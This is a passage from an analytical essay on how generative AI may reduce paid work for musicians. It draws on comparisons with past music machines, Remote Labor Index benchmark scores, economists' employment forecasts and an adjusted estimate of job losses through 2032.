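This comparison exaggerates what AI adds, because earlier machines had already removed many of those jobs. By 2022 a composer with sampled instruments, and perhaps one singer, could supply the music for a commercial, so AI eliminates one or two jobs instead of fifteen. But composing alone at a computer was the kind of work that people like Jan Hammer and Rick Marotta had moved into, so players who lose sessions now have one less alternative.

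### Moving to other work

A drum machine could not do the jobs that displaced drummers moved into. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the electronic calculator, which took over the work of people employed to do sums but could not do the jobs they retrained for. The paper argues that AI might be able to do the new jobs too, because its developers are trying to automate general intelligence instead of one task.

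AI's wider range of tasks leaves many musicians more exposed than the drummers' stories suggest, because they already depend on other work. In the 1980 survey of American musicians, nearly three-quarters also had jobs outside the performing arts. A guitarist who supports herself by writing advertising copy could lose both her session work and her day job to AI in the same year.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of employment, and the evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, with little effect on older workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly connected to whether employers had adopted generative AI. If AI is reducing hiring for junior jobs, displaced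 musicians will find it harder to change occupations, because they would usually have to start near the bottom.

Among creative freelancers, the clearest signs of lost work are for writers, whose advertised jobs fell after ChatGPT appeared. Illustrators, translators and voice actors may face the same competition, but the best current evidence for those fields is about whether AI can do the work, not whether it has taken work from people.

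Whether displaced workers can change occupations also depends on when each occupation shrinks. If AI takes over copywriting in 2025, jingles in 2027 and bookkeeping in 2030, a singer displaced in 2027 can still work as a bookkeeper for a few years. The labor economist Guy Berger expects staggered change like this. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he predicts a long series of sometimes rapid transitions, spread over years and probably decades, without lasting mass unemployment. The breadth argument holds only if many occupations shrink together. Hiring figures for separate occupations could show which pattern is occurring. So far, the Yale Budget Lab has found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

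### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues created in October 2025, is the best test of how many kinds of work AI can do. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 categories including animation, architecture, game design and audio. A professional had already completed each one, in 29 hours on average. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and produces its own version. Three people then compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

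The best agent in 2025 succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six of them. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* concluded that AI was "not close" to replacing remote workers. The testers had left out jobs that require contact with clients or teamwork, but they had also left out content writing, because AI could already do much of it. *Beyond the Hype* was therefore only partly right to describe the projects as the easy part of remote work.

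The scores then rose quickly.

| Model | Period | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 4.2 percent |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3 percent |

Some of the increase came from better testing conditions. The first agents had an hour for each project and little suitable software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize their work. But the model accounted for most of the latest jump. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 percent.

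Even the early agents matched professionals on several image projects, such as logos and advertisements. They also matched them at making sound effects for a video game and separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, but their voice-overs often sounded robotic. Only 14 of the projects, about 6 percent, involved composing, which is too few to measure progress in music.

The score of 41.3 percent comes from projects that had complete instructions, so nobody had to find out what the client really wanted. It does not show that AI can do 41 percent of jobs, or that 41 percent of freelancers will lose their work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, think that high scores would lead professionals to delegate tasks to AI and spend more of their time planning and checking. One of their examples is an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" that took a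 freelancer 30 hours. If AI reduced that to three hours of instructions and corrections, the arranger would keep her job but could do the work of ten, and commissions would have to increase tenfold to keep all ten arrangers fully employed.

Cost is one reason why employment can lag behind the scores. The median project in the index cost its client $200, and the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. Suppose a client spends all of that on an AI attempt and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, which at the latest score is 58.7 percent of the time. The average cost is $150 + 0.587 × $200, or $267, so it would be cheaper to hire the freelancer at once. On a project at the average price of $633, the same approach costs about $520 and saves 18 percent. AI compares better when an attempt costs less than the limit, as many do, and prices are falling. Cost causes no such delay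 in music, where a client can generate a song for a few cents.

If clients gave AI every project it could finish, freelancers would keep 59 percent of all projects. The total would then have to grow by 70 percent for freelancers to have as many as before.

### Improvement after purchase

A LinnDrum had the same capabilities in 1990 as on the day it left the factory. Manufacturers released better machines, but studios had to buy them to get the improvements. Samplers took about 20 years to progress from a second of sound to a full orchestra. AI companies can update a model that millions of people already use. The best score on the Remote Labor Index doubled about four times in 13 months, though it can double only once more before it approaches the maximum.

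Fast improvement makes it risky to specialize in whatever the machine does badly. Session drummers earned money for years by adding a real hi-hat to programmed drums. In mid-2026, a Center for AI Safety report mentioned transcribing music as a task that a skilled professional can do quickly but AI still could not do. The best AI score has more than doubled since then, so a musician would be unwise to spend two years training as a transcriber because of that example. The same report found that AI's success rate did not fall as projects took people longer, which makes it hard to predict which tasks will be safe.

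### Training on musicians' own work

Duke University's podcast Policy 360 describes how a reporter asked an AI music website for an Americana song in the style of the singer Tift Merritt. The site instantly produced one with a voice much like hers and themes similar to those of her most popular song. The podcast contrasts this with the camera, which threatened portrait painters' livelihoods but did not extract any labor from them.

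Samplers used musicians' work before AI did, sometimes without permission. In the 1980s, a producer who wanted an unusual player's sound had to hire that player, imitate the sound by hand or sample a particular recording. With AI, a singer who develops a new style may have it to herself for less time.

Training on their work also gives musicians a claim to payment that violinists never had against synthesizer makers. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that 88 percent of the about 10,100 people who replied online to a British government consultation wanted AI companies to license copyrighted work in all cases. Licensing would mainly affect who gets the money. Even if fees made a generated song ten times as expensive, a Suno subscriber would pay $5 to $10 for each download, far less than a singer's fee.

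### Customers who cannot play

Earlier machines usually left some work for a musician who could operate them. The reporter who asked an AI to imitate Tift Merritt needed no musician. When a shop owner uses AI to make her own jingle, no musician gets the work, not even a better-paid one who operates the machine.

People have previously overestimated what amateurs can do with new equipment. Commentators have claimed for years that a musician with a laptop can match a high-end studio, and some critics of copyright argued that recordings therefore needed less legal protection. Pager and Priest concluded that those critics had overstated their case. But recording at home still required someone who could play and sing. With AI, a customer who can do neither can get a song by typing a description, although a customer with no musical training may be worse at recognizing a dull one.

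### Live performance and attachment to artists

Many people pay for a human performance, and this is the most direct reply to the breadth argument. A generative system cannot play at a wedding or lead a choir, and more than half of the streaming users in Deezer's survey objected to a favorite artist leaving most of a track to AI. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues thought personal care, health and other in-person services were the most likely to grow by 2030, and live performance fits that pattern.

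But live work may not help the people who lose recording work. A session singer has no audience of her own, and an artist with one still has to pay for the tour. A musician interviewed in Duke University's *AI Music is Singing Like a Canary in a Coal Mine* (2026) says that managers, travel and studio time have not become cheaper. Many artists used recording income to cover such costs, and she expects AI music to reduce the value of recordings by at least another quarter within three years.

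This reply would gain support if the number of paid live engagements and their inflation-adjusted fees rose as recording work fell. The best records would follow individual players, because they could show whether former session musicians were getting the engagements.

### Unmet demand for music

Many small businesses, podcasters and game developers would like original music but could never afford it. If AI makes it cheap, they may buy much more, and some may hire musicians to improve it. Berger thinks analysts of AI generally pay too little attention to demand.

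*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when it cost the same as a person, because firms then had no savings to expand with. The number of people displaced depended on how strongly customers responded to lower prices.

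In that simulation, firms that expand can hire people as well as AI. But an extra AI song requires no players, so higher demand helps musicians only if some of the new customers also hire them. Suppose a city's advertisers used to commission 100 jingles a year, with five people on each, or 500 paid places. If AI raised the number to 10,000 and all the old commissions went to AI too, one jingle in 20 would need one paid person to restore the 500 places, which is not an absurd proportion. A survey could test this by asking first-time buyers whether they went on to pay a singer, player or composer.

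### New uses

Many people first treated the synthesizer as an imitation orchestra, but within a few years musicians had built whole genres on sounds no orchestra could make. Generative AI may also be at the imitation stage. Duke University describes how the composers John Supko and Bill Seaman made their 2014 album *s_traits* with software Supko had written. They gave it nearly 110 hours of audio they had recorded or composed, sorted through hundreds of drafts, and each chose 13 sketches to develop into finished tracks. This may have taken more human work than ordinary composing.

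Woodbridge and O'Hare make a related prediction about creative work in general. They expect technical skill to become a utility, like electricity, so that people pay for taste and intention instead.

New uses can take a long time to arrive. Monet exhibited *Impression, Sunrise* in 1874, 35 years after photography became public, when most of the portrait painters of 1839 were old or dead. Under the breadth argument, AI may be able to do the new tasks too, as it already writes many of the instructions for other AI systems. A new kind of musical job, with its own advertisements and rates of pay, would be convincing evidence against this if it survived several generations of better models.

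### Slow adoption

Employers often take decades to reorganize around a new technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave this as a reason to expect modest effects from AI, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Slow adoption would give musicians time to retire or retrain.

Individuals have taken up AI faster than those examples suggest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years, sooner than the personal computer or the internet did. But that figure includes people who use chatbots for personal tasks, such as finding recipes, so it provides little evidence of adoption by employers.

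How much a business has to change is probably a better guide to how quickly it will adopt a technology. A factory had to rearrange its machines to benefit from electric motors, while a cinema only had to install loudspeakers and dismiss the band, and most cinemas did so within a few years. An advertising agency can switch to AI music even more easily. The case for slow adoption is therefore much stronger for hospitals or law firms than for agencies that commission jingles. The case would be stronger in music if agencies that had used AI for several years still commissioned about as many composers and singers as before.

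Recessions may also speed up adoption. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs, who found that companies have mostly automated routine jobs during downturns. In 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. Cinema owners likewise dropped many of their remaining orchestras in the Depression. Employment in a healthy economy is therefore weak evidence of how many people AI could displace.

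The American economy has not yet had a wave of AI layoffs. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. But unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Goldman Sachs expects companies to keep hiring and firing few people for another year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

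### What forecasters expect

If AI were about to close off most other occupations, forecasts for the whole economy should show it. Most do not.

Karger and colleagues asked economists to predict the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in early 2025. The economists gave one forecast based on how fast they expected AI to improve, and others for slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The average economist gave that scenario a 14 percent chance.

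Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 339 experts every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the panel's forecast for office jobs with much gloomier forecasts from some AI company leaders. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of American economists.

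| Forecast | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Economists, expected AI progress (Karger and colleagues) | Participation of 61.0 percent in 2030 and 58.3 percent in 2050 |
| Economists, slow AI progress (Karger and colleagues) | Participation of 59.2 percent in 2050 |
| Economists, rapid AI progress (Karger and colleagues) | Participation of 55.0 percent in 2050 |
| Expert panel (Wladawsky-Berger) | White-collar employment up 2 percent by 2030 |
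| Some AI company leaders (Wladawsky-Berger) | Unemployment of at least 10 to 20 percent by 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs (Lichtenberg) | Up to 9 percent of workers displaced, and another 3 percent off employment from slower hiring |
| Poll of economists (Chicago Booth Review) | Fewer than 10 percent expect AI to raise unemployment substantially within ten years; almost two-thirds are uncertain |

Labor force participation is forecast to fall even if AI progress is slow, largely because the population is aging. The gap between the 2050 forecasts for slow and rapid progress is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people in today's adult population of 270 million.

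Short-term forecasts are cautious too. In a panel run by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job website, 52 percent of forecasters thought AI would be at least a mild drag on American employment over the next year, while 35 percent expected a net gain.

Some of these forecasts may already be out of date. Karger and colleagues surveyed the economists between October 2025 and February 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent. Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of displacement from 6 or 7 percent in 2025 to 9 percent in 2026 without changing its productivity assumption. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Faster progress alone would not settle that disagreement, and past machines are among the few sources of evidence on it.

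### Adjusting the estimate for musicians

The share of the job that a machine could do best explained the size of past losses, which gives some basis for adjusting the forecast. In the four electronic cases, machines did part of the work, and the average loss in a segment was about 30 percent in ten years. Sound film supplied the whole performance, and the loss was about 80 percent. A generative system also supplies the whole performance, but some clients will keep hiring people because they want to own the copyright, work with a known artist or discuss what they need. This suggests a loss between the two figures, and the midpoint is 55 percent.

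Because AI can do a wider range of tasks, it also exposes more of musicians' paid work. The earlier calculation assumed that 4 to 10 percent of that work was exposed, including some composing. Adding more singing, arranging and production might raise that to 10 to 20 percent. This range is a guess, but a far higher figure is unlikely by 2032 because so much of musicians' work is in churches, lessons and live engagements.

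If 15 percent of musicians' paid work is exposed and 55 percent of that is lost, their paid work would shrink by about 8 percent. If the number of musicians would otherwise have grown by 5 percent, it would instead fall by about 4 percent.

The earlier forecast for the number of musicians, from 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more, also used past census counts. Those counts can't be adjusted for AI's wider range of tasks, so both columns of the table use only the calculation based on exposed work.

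| Outcome by the end of 2032 | Past machines alone | Adjusted for breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work lost in exposed segments | About 40 percent (26 to 62) | About 55 percent (30 to 80) |
| Number of American musicians | 2 percent fewer to 4 percent more | 12 percent fewer to 2 percent more |
| Best guess for that number | About 2 percent more | About 4 percent fewer |

The number of musicians could easily fall by less, because many players who lose recording work would still call themselves musicians and take other playing jobs for less money.

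The range of occupations a machine can work in hardly affects this calculation, but it does affect what happens to the displaced players. Of the 93 dismissed Washington cinema musicians whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics could trace, 22 had no job a year later and 21 had moved to other occupations. If machines had also eliminated half of those 21 jobs, and the musicians affected had found no other work, about 32 would have been unemployed, or one in three instead of one in four.

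That is a pessimistic assumption for the next few years. If Goldman Sachs is right, fewer than one in ten workers will be displaced, so most occupations would remain open, though with more applicants. Former session players would have the best chances in work that requires them to be present, such as teaching or care, and the worst in work done alone at a computer, which Marotta turned to when the drum sessions ran out.
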